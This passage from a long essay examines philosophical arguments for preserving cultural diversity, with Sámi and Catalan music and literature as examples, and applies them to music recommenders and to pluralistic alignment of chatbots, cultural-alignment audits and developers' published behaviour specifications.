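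Kymlicka gives the strongest rights to indigenous peoples and national minorities, whom larger states absorbed by force. He gives immigrants weaker rights because he thinks they gave up access to their first culture when they chose to move. On this view, Sámi music would have a stronger claim than Somali music to be recommended in Finland, although neither a Sámi child nor a child of Somali immigrants chose their situation. Finnish music is a harder case because Finnish speakers have their own state and schools but are a small minority on a worldwide streaming service.

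The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the third premise. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he argues that people need cultural materials, but that these needn't come from one culture. He draws on the novelist Salman Rushdie's image of the modern self as a mix of many influences. Americans, for example, have long drawn on the Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales, which don't belong to any single cultural structure. Metcalfe (2000), in *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, similarly holds that our interest is in having culture generally rather than any particular culture. A page of songs from ten countries would meet that interest even if none of the songs was Finnish.

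Kymlicka replies that borrowed materials become meaningful only when they enter a shared social life, usually through a shared language. Americans, for example, know the Grimms' tales in English. This is a good point about language, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nearly all speakers of Northern Sámi also speak Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish. If Sámi culture disappeared, they would still have songs and stories in those languages, but they would lose their own. Whether that loss is an injustice or only a sad change depends on how strong the third premise is.

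Another difficulty is that children may have no interest in keeping a culture they never acquired. Heyd gives the example of Yiddish newspapers in America, which served the first generation of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe. Without such papers, the immigrants' children would grow up reading English and have no interest in Yiddish, as mostly happened, and it is unclear that they lost anything they had an interest in keeping. The philosopher Charles Taylor takes the opposite view of Québec, where language policies "actively seek to create members of the community" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A music service may not want to create members of a Finnish community in this sense, but exposure forms tastes, so a service that plays teenagers only American pop is also creating members of a community.

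### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people are fallible and cannot know in advance which ways of living are best. They can find out only if some of them try "different experiments of living" and others see the results. Pressure to conform stops these experiments, so a society that wants to improve should leave room for variety. Mill also applies the idea to whole peoples. In passages that Heyd discusses, Mill credits Europe's progress to its diversity of character and culture, and worries that education, easier communication and trade are making everyone alike.

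Heyd objects that cultures aren't experiments, because nobody designed them to test anything. Individuals need varied options, but one rich culture can provide them. A Finn can choose among opera, rap, metal and tango, all in Finnish.

Mill also preferred mixing cultures to conserving them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that a Breton or a Basque was better off joining the French nation than staying apart. He assumed that enough examples of the original types would remain after peoples blended. That assumption looks optimistic, since Breton has lost most of its speakers since then.

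An argument from the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh avoids Heyd's objection. He argues that no culture can express every human value, so each neglects some, and that even a culture people could never live by can let them see their own from outside. On this view, a Finnish listener can benefit from joik without wanting to become Sámi. The argument favours foreign works at least as much as local ones, since a Finn learns little about the limits of Finnish culture from hearing more Finnish songs. It also applies to some works better than others. A translated novel may well change how a reader sees their own country, but one unfamiliar song between two hits probably won't.

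### A rich structure for those who come later

Mill argued for protecting variety from interference. In a 1985 essay, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whether a liberal state may go further and fund it. He thought no government should justify its spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is a better use of time than watching football, which seems to rule out public money for art.

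Dworkin's solution was to support the structure of a culture rather than anybody's favourite parts of it. He argued that people can value only what their language and artistic traditions make possible, and that they are better off when this structure offers more distinct possibilities. We inherited it from others, and should therefore see ourselves as "trustees for protecting the richness of our culture" for people who will live in it later. Officials may spend money on this, provided they look for diversity and innovation in the culture as a whole rather than try to reward what they consider excellent.

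Critics doubt that this avoids favouritism. In *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, Hume (2024) discusses the philosopher Harry Brighouse's objection that funding decisions appear to set worldviews against each other, as when Christian and Islamic art compete for funding. Brighouse also argues that arts programmes meant to enliven a poor city favour art lovers, and that it would be fairer to redistribute wealth and let the residents spend it as they like.

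Hume answers that arts funding can give everyone "cultural literacy", shared ideas for understanding themselves and one another. People who never enter a gallery benefit too, because the arts change public spaces and the way people talk. This claim is partly empirical, and Hume accepts that a policy must achieve its stated aim effectively compared with the alternatives, which would presumably include schools.

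Like the commonality measure, this argument favours recommending joik to everyone, not just to people who already love it. But Dworkin shows only that a state may protect a rich cultural structure. A private company is already free to do so, and the argument does not oblige it to.

### Fairness to people who use small languages

Fairness can require support for works in small languages. Nobody chooses their first language. A work in a small language has fewer buyers to share its costs, and it gives a recommender less data to learn from. The people who make and enjoy such works are therefore worse off for reasons unrelated to their choices or to the quality of the works. Whoever can reduce this disadvantage with little sacrifice should do so. UNESCO's declaration supports part of this argument. Article 5 says that all people should be able to create and disseminate their work in the language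 of their choice, particularly their mother tongue, and Article 6 says that care should be taken so that all cultures can make themselves known.

The political philosopher Brian Barry disputes the conclusion in *Culture and Equality* (2001). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry thinks justice requires a reasonable range of equal opportunities, not equal access to every particular choice. He distinguishes culture, which affects the opportunities people want to take, from physical disability, which takes opportunities away. On this view, a Sámi singer is free to sing in English and must accept a smaller audience if they prefer Sámi. Barry's critics reply that an opportunity isn't worth much if taking it requires too great a sacrifice, and giving up Northern Sámi may well be too great a sacrifice for someone who writes songs in it.

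Some of the disadvantage should trouble even Barry. In an earlier example, a service underrated a Finnish song because only ten people had heard it. Correcting that error means playing the song to more people, which holds it to the same standard as an American hit. If 60% of people like a song, the share of ten listeners who like it will usually be within about 31 percentage points of that figure, and the share of 200 listeners within about 7.

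If the company gives the song more plays than an accurate estimate would justify because its language has few speakers, this is compensation. Barry rejects such compensation, and it places some burden on listeners as well as the company. Fairness is a strong reason for the 200 trials but a weaker reason for a permanent slot.

### Many small choices

Everyone in a country can prefer the global hit to the local song and still be sorry when nobody records local songs any more.

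Suppose 100,000 people speak a small language and use the same music service. Each has time for either local music or global hits, and would enjoy the hits more by an amount worth €2 a year. Local musicians can keep recording only if at least 60,000 people play their music. 80,000 of the speakers would each pay €10 a year to keep local music being made, perhaps for weddings, for their children or in case they want it later, and the other 20,000 don't care whether it continues.

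Someone who switches to the hits gains €2 for certain. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that their choice decides whether local music survives, the expected loss from switching is €10/10,000, or a tenth of a cent. Everyone therefore has good reason to switch, but if everyone does, local music will no longer be recorded.

| Per year | Everyone plays the hits | 60,000 people play local music |
|---|---|---|
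| Extra enjoyment from the hits | €200,000 | €80,000 |
| Value of a living local repertoire | €0 | €800,000 |
| Total | €200,000 | €880,000 |

Together they lose €680,000 a year, although nobody has chosen badly. This is a free-rider problem, which Hume explains arises with goods such as clean air that people can enjoy without paying, so each has an incentive to let others pay.

A recommender that scores every song against each listener's taste makes the switch for everyone, probably sooner than they would have themselves. It could also solve the problem, because it can guide 60,000 people at once, which no listener can do. They could all come from the 80,000 who care, and each would give up €2 to keep something worth €10. The service could find them by asking, although some would decline in the hope that others would do it for them.

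The state could instead fund the recordings through grants. If they cost €300,000 a year and everyone played the hits, the total would be €200,000 + €800,000 − €300,000 = €700,000. That is far better than losing the music, and nobody's playlist would have to change. But this assumes that people would value a repertoire just as highly when hardly anyone listened to it.

Most of the premises are empirical, and evidence could show any of them to be false in a particular country:

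- **Listeners lose little by playing local music.** Existing estimates of what different recommenders are worth to listeners are unstable, and none covers this choice.
- **Streaming decides whether musicians can continue.** Many also live on concerts, grants and listeners abroad.
- **Local listening is falling towards the threshold.** French artists do well in the French charts, so France may have no collapse to prevent.
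- **People would pay to keep the repertoire.** In the example, the policy breaks even if the 80,000 value it at €1.50 each. Surveys may exaggerate such values, because saying yes costs nothing.
- **The loss is hard to reverse.** If musicians start recording again as soon as people miss them, the damage is small. If children have stopped learning the language, it may be permanent.

The argument still depends on two moral premises. The first is that the value people place on music they seldom listen to should count, and the second is that a service may act on that value. The first seems easy to accept, since we count the value of a hospital to people who aren't ill. The argument is most convincing for music in a small language with few listeners elsewhere, and least convincing for music from a large country with a thriving music industry.

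### Exchange and mixture

Perhaps the benefits of cultural exchange justify the decline of some local traditions. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Creative Destruction* (2002) that cultural exchange makes societies more alike but increases the variety within each. The law article *Cultural Dissent* likewise describes modern society as "increasingly homogeneous across cultures and heterogeneous within them".

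Suppose two countries each have 10 musical styles, with none in common. After they begin to trade, four of the 20 styles die out and the other 16 become available in both countries. The world has fewer styles, but each person can choose from 16 instead of 10. If diversity matters because it gives people choice, nearly everyone has gained.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah helps explain why the loss might not matter. According to Heyd, Appiah welcomes diversity within a society, on certain conditions, but thinks differences between societies are good only from the viewpoint of a "liberal spectator". Someone comparing the two countries from outside would regret losing the old contrast, but the people who live in them have more to listen to.

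The gain depends on styles moving in both directions. If the first country's ten styles replace the second's, each country still has ten, but the world has lost half its styles. The Melbourne finding that Spotify's algorithmic playlists were much alike in every country looks more like replacement than exchange, though it concerns one company's playlists and so doesn't refute Cowen's claim about trade in general. The gain may also be temporary. Heyd values differences between societies because they can invigorate the cultures that interact, but once both countries have the same 16 styles, neither has anything new to offer the other.

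In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), Appiah also defends cultural mixture, which he calls "contamination", for its own sake, and treats purity as an illusion. The tango, for example, came to Finland from abroad shortly before the First World War, and many Finns now regard it as a national tradition. A system built in 1910 to protect Finnish music from foreign competition might have kept the tango out.

Waldron is harsher about deliberate preservation. *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* applies Karl Popper's criticism of tribal nostalgia to modern identity politics, and suggests that reviving old bonds is futile and inauthentic among people who already know other ways of life. Jeffers (2015) disagrees in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, arguing that keeping up a custom so that one's group continues is praiseworthy and sometimes, as resistance to colonialism and racism, obligatory.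 This argument has some force for the Sámi, whose languages Finnish schools long discouraged, but as a reason to repair an injustice rather than to value diversity itself. Heyd observes that such policies usually stem from guilt about past suppression rather than from diversity as an ideal.

The case for cultural mixing is a strong objection to any system that rewards only pure traditional forms. A recommender that gave extra weight only to unaccompanied joik would penalise a Sámi rapper for mixing traditions, as musicians have always done. The same argument is a much weaker objection to supporting Sámi musicians whatever they play, because mixing requires distinct traditions to draw on.

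### Museum pieces, paternalism and the cost to listeners

Barry's second objection, as Heyd reports it, is that a more diverse world isn't better in itself, because we always have to ask whom it enriches. If no Sámi wanted to sing joik any more, a service that kept old recordings on its home pages for curious Finns would be treating the culture as a museum piece. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly sees no reason to preserve fossilised cultures that can't serve their own members. The objection is hard to answer when a culture has no willing members left, but it doesn't apply to musicians who are recording new songs and can't reach the people who would like them.

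Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Hume gives the example of a law that makes everyone observe the Sabbath, which fails to respect people's ability to govern their own lives. Putting a joik in slot four is far milder, because the listener can skip it, but the company's attitude could still be paternalistic if it thinks pop is bad for people.

The arguments from fairness and collective action don't have this fault, because they appeal to other people's interests or to something the listener would pay to keep. They are open to a different objection, that the service uses one person's attention to benefit others. Telling listeners about the policy and letting them turn it off would answer much of that objection, but it would allow some free-riding.

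How much the complaint matters depends on how much relevance is lost. In the ten-slot example, a rule requiring four Finnish songs and one Sámi song reduced predicted relevance by 9%. Replacing only the tenth English song with the Sámi one would reduce it from 8.10 to 7.78, or about 4%. If the service did this on one page in twenty, the average loss would be about 0.2%.

When the loss is that small, even a modest benefit to Sámi musicians seems enough to justify it. But a 9% loss on every page, for people who pay for good recommendations, needs a better justification than a general belief that diversity is good.

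### Three different things to preserve

Someone who wants to preserve cultural diversity may want to preserve a particular culture, variety itself, or people's ability to keep a culture going. An engineer would have to write a different rule for each aim.

| | A particular culture | Variety as such | People's ability to keep a culture going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the recommender | Reserve a share of slots for joik | Add whatever differs most from the rest of the page | Give new songs by Sámi musicians a fair trial with people likely to enjoy them |
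| A joik singer starts rapping in Northern Sámi | The songs may no longer count | They count less if the page already has rap | They count as before |
| A Malian album is as unlike the rest of the page as joik is | It can't replace the joik | It would do just as well | It makes no difference |
| Sámi listeners lose interest after a real chance to hear the music | The share stays the same | Joik stays as long as it differs from the rest | The system recommends less of it |

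Musschenga's argument fits the first column best, because Musschenga finds value in particular cultures whatever their members want. Mill, Dworkin and Parekh give reasons for variety, but not for any one tradition. Kymlicka's theory belongs in the last column because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the purpose of minority rights in it is to empower members to continue their practices for as long as they wish, not to freeze cultures. The demand for fairness fits there too. The collective-action argument can support either the first column or the last, depending on whether people would pay to keep the old songs or to have musicians who go on writing new ones.

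The option in the last column is the easiest to defend. It allows cultures to mix and doesn't keep a culture alive against its members' wishes. Most listeners also give up very little, because the trials go mainly to people who may like the songs, but this means the option does little for everyone else's cultural literacy.

One objection is that liberal societies already provide what is needed to preserve cultural diversity. In *Cultural Success*, the political theorist Alan Patten considers the argument that the best way to help a culture succeed is to give individuals the freedom to adapt it, which ordinary liberal rights already guarantee. But freedom of expression doesn't help people find the works they would enjoy. A Sámi singer can upload any song they like, but in such a large catalogue, the people who would enjoy it may never notice it.

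It is harder to tell when people have really lost interest. Heyd, citing Appiah, notes that a culture's inner decline is often difficult to distinguish from the effects of outside pressure. Low listening figures aren't enough to show a loss of interest, because they may reflect years in which the service hardly played the music. To test this, the service could recommend new Sámi songs to a randomly chosen group of young Sámi speakers for a year or two, then stop and see what they search for. If they search for more Sámi music than a similar group that never got the recommendations, lack of exposure was part of the reason for the low figures. But there are only a few thousand young speakers, so the experiment could detect only a fairly large difference.

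## Who should decide which values the system follows

If a music service gives new songs by Sámi musicians a fair chance, somebody has to decide who counts as a Sámi musician, how many plays a fair chance requires, and when the service may stop. An engineer will make these decisions if nobody else does. The categories are hardest to define where a language, a state and a culture have different borders, as they do for a Catalan speaker in Barcelona.

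### Three rules for a listener in Barcelona

Catalan has roughly ten million speakers. Most live in Spain, but it is also the official language of Andorra, and some people speak it in southern France and on Sardinia.

Suppose a service has ten slots to fill for a listener who speaks Catalan at home. Its model gives the top ten American songs relevance scores from 0.90 to 0.72. The top four songs in English by Swedish acts score from 0.71 to 0.68, the top four in Spanish by singers from Madrid from 0.67 to 0.64, and the top four in Catalan from 0.63 to 0.60. EU quotas don't cover music, but imagine a rule reserved four of the slots. The service would fill them with the highest-scoring songs the rule allows.

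| Rule | What fills the four slots | Songs in Catalan | Total relevance of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | American songs | 0 | 8.10 |
| Four songs by artists from the EU | Swedish songs in English | 0 | 7.88 |
| Four songs by artists from Spain | Songs in Spanish from Madrid | 0 | 7.72 |
| Four songs in Catalan | Songs in Catalan | 4 | 7.56 |

A politician could defend any of the three rules as protecting cultural diversity, but only the last one puts a Catalan song on the page. A Catalan band from Barcelona would count under the other two as well, but it loses its place to higher-scoring songs that also count.

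For video, Spain's 2022 audiovisual law deals with this by putting one quota inside another. Half of the required European works must be in an official language of Spain, and 40% of that half must be in a regional one such as Catalan, Basque or Galician. For a catalogue of 1,000 titles, the law requires 300 European works, including 150 in Spain's official languages, of which 60 must be in regional ones. But these rules apply only to services under Spanish jurisdiction, which excludes Netflix.

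Nationality is a tolerable stand-in for culture in Finland or Estonia, where most people who make music in the main language live in one state. It works badly for Catalan music, because a rule based on Spanish nationality would include a singer from Madrid and exclude one from Andorra. Language works better but also misclassifies some music. Roma musicians in Barcelona developed Catalan rumba in the 1950s and sang most of it in Spanish, so a language rule would exclude much of it while accepting an American-style ballad with Catalan words. People also disagree about what counts as Catalan. Linguists generally treat Valencian as a variety of Catalan, but some Valencians insist that it is a separate language.

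A service could avoid some of these problems by recording an artist's home, the language of a song and its musical tradition as separate labels. The label that matters would then depend on the aim, such as the song's language for keeping a language in use, or the artist's home for helping musicians in Catalonia earn a living.

### How a state could favour official culture

In 1968, under Franco's dictatorship, Joan Manuel Serrat was due to represent Spain at the Eurovision Song Contest and wanted to sing in Catalan. The authorities refused and sent Massiel, who sang the song in Spanish and won. Both singers would have counted equally toward a quota based on nationality, so a state can meet such a quota while suppressing one of its own languages.

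A government with power over recommendations could suppress works without banning them. It could define the protected category as works that express "national values" and appoint the people who certify them. The system would then rank other works lower. People tend to hear about a ban, but a singer whose song drops from slot 3 to slot 300 may never find out why the audience disappeared. Regional governments could do the same on a smaller scale, for example by deciding that rumba in Spanish isn't really Catalan.

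Criteria based on facts, such as the language of the lyrics, are harder to abuse than judgements of cultural worth. Abuse is also less likely if the certifying body is independent of ministers, publishes its decisions and has to answer to a court. These safeguards don't make the rules neutral, since choosing nationality over language as the criterion favours Madrid in the example.

### Six candidates for the job

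| Claimant | What they know best | Who can overrule or replace them | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What they enjoy and what the music is for | Nobody needs to, on their own page | Leaving it to others to support works that everyone wants to keep |
| Platform | What people play, skip and search for | Shareholders, regulators and departing subscribers | Favouring works that cost it less |
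| Model developer | How its model behaves across many uses | Much the same groups | Spreading one default across the world |
| State | Public budgets, schools and the law | Voters and courts, in a democracy | Favouring official culture |
| Professional editors | The works | Their employers | Favouring the taste of their own circle |
| Communities whose works are at stake | What the works mean and which labels are wrong | Often unclear | Leaders shutting out members who mix traditions |

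The listener in Barcelona has the strongest claim to decide what appears on their own page, because nobody else knows whether they want Catalan songs. But they have no right to decide what a million other people hear, and they can't ask for a new band from Valencia they have never heard of. The platform could probably find that band's likely fans within weeks, but it has little reason to keep recommending the band if a trial doesn't increase listening. A model developer has even less reason to try, since only about one person in 800 worldwide speaks Catalan.

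The governments of Spain and Catalonia are both elected, and they could write different rules for the same ten slots. An editor at a Catalan radio station may know the songs better than anyone, but the German broadcaster's editors described earlier mostly recommended entertainment when they had no diversity target. The paper that introduced the commonality measure calls for editors to answer to the people who share a culture. In Catalonia, those people might disagree about whether a rumba singer shares their culture.

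It seems safer to divide these decisions among several groups. Listeners could have the final say over what appears on their own pages, and communities could correct the labels. An elected body should set any compulsory minimum, because a minimum takes something from people who haven't agreed to it. Editors could choose works within the category, while the company builds the system and publishes how it works. The drawback is that each group can blame another when something goes wrong.

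Stray and colleagues also want many groups to have a say. They argue that a recommender has to serve users, producers, platforms and people who don't use it, and they suggest learning what these groups value through surveys, interviews, participatory design and organised deliberation. For their own list of values, they combined four existing compilations, including a large BBC study of users, and then consulted about 40 people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The participants rated how important each value was for a particular kind of recommender and discussed the values in small groups.

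This is a reasonable way to discover which values matter to people who work on recommenders. It is less likely to reveal what matters to a songwriter in Valencia. Several of the paper's authors worked for Meta, Google or Spotify. Stray and colleagues don't present the list as universal, and they say the hardest step, finding a process for resolving trade-offs between groups, is still an open problem in the field.

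### Three kinds of pluralism and ten great novels

When someone asks a chatbot for ten great novels, it has to decide what kind of answer to give, since it has no page of slots to divide. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI to represent or serve many different values, instead of what *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls a "Silicon Valley default". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

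An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A model can do this for a moral question with three or four serious positions, but far more than ten novels have a reasonable claim to greatness. A chatbot could probably come closest by giving a few short lists based on different standards, such as critics' favourites and readers' favourites, with a sentence on why they differ.

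Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support, but somebody also has to set that minimum. If a novel needed the support of 1% of the world's readers, a book known only to Catalan speakers could not qualify.

A *steerable* model faithfully reflects whatever perspective it is given. Asked for ten great novels from a Catalan point of view, it might start with *Tirant lo Blanc*, a chivalric romance from 1490, and Mercè Rodoreda's *La plaça del Diamant*. This is useful for people who ask. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype people and hide the differences among them. For example, a Catalan speaker who loves Japanese crime fiction may not want a reading list about the Spanish Civil War.

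*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a changed answer isn't necessarily a faithful one. Adding the word "Catalan" could produce a different list that Catalan readers would still find odd. Models may also differentiate too little between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' results for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, whereas survey data from real people did not.

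A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the chosen population, and M and H stand for the model and the humans. If 30% of Spanish readers consider *Don Quixote* the greatest novel, the model should name it in 30% of conversations. Each person may still get only one view, so this form can give a population variety without giving any individual much.

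The result depends heavily on which population the model is meant to match. Suppose every Catalan speaker would name a Catalan novel and nobody else would. A model matched to the whole world would name a Catalan novel in about one conversation in 800, and a model matched to Spain in about one in five or six. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general system such as ChatGPT, and there is no obvious answer. They recommend this kind of matching mainly for modelling a population's views, for example when piloting a survey. That seems right, because a curator that matched the world's current tastes would mostly recommend works that are already famous.

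For an open request, combining the first two forms looks best. The chatbot could offer a varied list, briefly explain how it chose, and adapt if the reader wants something else. Training would have to reward such answers, and the Community Alignment work described earlier suggests that this requires showing annotators varied answers.

### Why cultural alignment is hard to audit

A regulator who wanted a model to represent Catalan culture fairly would need a way to check whether it did. Researchers often give models questions from international surveys of values and compare the answers with those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how far such results can be trusted for five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

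Researchers took 180 opinion questions and changed only the layout, for example by reversing the order of the options. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the human data, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, so reordering the options could change an answer by more than the typical difference between countries.

In a second test, the models judged 600 pairs of job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had a large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (effect size 0.77) but almost none on their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). An auditor who tested only attitudes to hierarchy would have concluded that the models were stable.

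Khan and colleagues also grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers, so part of the problem is assuming that a few questions can sum up a culture.

In their last test, Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries would, and measured how far the answers were from those of real people. On average, this distance was 6.14 times the distance between people from different countries. With prompts optimised by software, it was still 1.94 times. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's views than a model trying to imitate that nation.

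That conclusion may be too harsh. The human figures appear to be national averages, while a model picks one option per question. Suppose half of a country's citizens answer 0 and half answer 1, for an average of 0.5, and a neighbouring country averages 0.55. The two averages are only 0.05 apart, but every citizen of the first country is 0.5 away from its average. By this measure, an individual Catalan would also represent Catalans poorly. A fairer test would compare the model with individuals, or compare the spread of its answers with the spread of theirs.

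Whoever writes the answer options in an audit can largely determine what it finds. One paper reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In a later case study, Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of 11 countries when the model had to favour one side. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time. This doesn't prove that the model was unbiased, since a biased person might also pick the polite answer.

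Suppose an auditor asks a model for ten great novels in 50 wordings, and the share of books not originally in English ranges from 10% to 40%. A company could publish the 40% figure and a critic the 10% figure, and both would be accurate. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results. An auditor of curatorial AI could also count the titles the model recommends, over many wordings and in several languages, instead of asking it survey questions. The models in the study are now several generations old. Newer ones may be steadier, but an auditor would have to show that.

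### What the developers have published

AI companies publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith point out in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's model Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want it to favour approaches that don't lead to "a homogenization of views". On political and social topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and represent several perspectives where there is no consensus. Businesses that build on the model can change this default, for example to offer debate practice.

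Askell and Carlsmith admit their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and aim for judgements that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with. They would rather start from a world about as diverse as today's than risk a "less pluralistic and more centralized path", even one based on values that now sound appealing. These passages are about opinions, ethics and political power, so a model could follow all of them and still recommend the same few novels to everyone.

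OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits both set. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

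Pluralism isn't one of the five values, although human agency is similar. Human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which could be a reason to mention novels a reader has never heard of. The new version also has a default on following relevant social norms, but people in Barcelona might reasonably disagree about which society's norms are relevant.

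Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, observes that particular groups write documents like Claude's constitution, so the models may take on those groups' cultural perspectives. One remedy is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI system through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Pourdavood notes that a model trained on the resulting principles showed less measured bias than a comparison model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it argues for AI that more people can "help shape".

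These exercises are better than nothing, but a proportional sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include about one Catalan speaker. Small cultures would need larger samples, and someone would have to decide which cultures qualify. The companies also decide what to do with the answers.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* that Anthropic should tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would give outsiders a standard that the company didn't write. The Declaration includes a right to take part freely in the cultural life of the community, but it can't settle whether a list of ten novels should include a Catalan one.

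### Community control of cultural data

Communities can also gain influence by controlling the data that models learn from. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for Indigenous peoples to have authority over data about them and to benefit from its use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applied a similar idea. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of recorded speech in Māori in ten days, then built its own speech recognition software instead of handing the recordings to a large technology company.

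Catalonia has done almost the opposite. Its government and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center run a project, Aina, that encourages people to donate voice recordings and makes language data freely available to make it easier for companies to support Catalan. Both choices are understandable, since Māori speakers have more reason to fear that outsiders will profit from a language that colonial schools once punished children for speaking, while Catalan speakers may worry more that technology companies will ignore them.

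Withholding data has a particular drawback in curation, because a language model can't recommend a novel it has no information about. But a model doesn't need the full text to recommend a book, so a community could share titles, summaries and reviews in its own words and keep the works themselves out of training.

A Catalan association could also run its own model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with separate models for particular communities and another model merges their answers. The association could withdraw its model if a company misused it, but whoever controls the merging would still decide how much the Catalan answer counts. The paper's own method is to train a single small model to give several perspectives, which removes the merging step but means the community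 would have no model of its own to withdraw.

### Whether a global company can avoid choosing

Many people would object that a company in San Francisco should not decide what readers in Barcelona consider great literature. Nobody in Catalonia elected the company, and the same default may reach users in nearly every country, so a mistake could affect far more people than one made by a local newspaper.

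The company can reply that it can't avoid having a default. If someone asks only for ten great novels, the chatbot has to choose ten, and picking the most popular, picking at random or relying on the training data would each favour some books over others. Stray and colleagues similarly argue that a rule against promoting falsehoods doesn't determine which true stories a news recommender should show, so its designers need some idea of what is good as well as what is bad. The chatbot could first ask which languages the person reads in, and often should, but it would still have to choose books within those languages.

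The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the company should choose alone. Everyone has to drive on the same side of the road, but carmakers don't decide which side. A company could let Catalan librarians and critics draw up the starting list for readers of Catalan, publish how it uses the list, and let readers ignore it. The company would still choose whom to consult, so outsiders would need to know whom it chose and be able to object.

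Letting governments make the whole decision would be worse in some countries. If a regime like Franco's told a developer to stop recommending novels in Catalan, readers would be better off if the company refused. So it is reasonable to let elected governments require that some works be easy to find, but much riskier to let any government ban a model from mentioning certain works.
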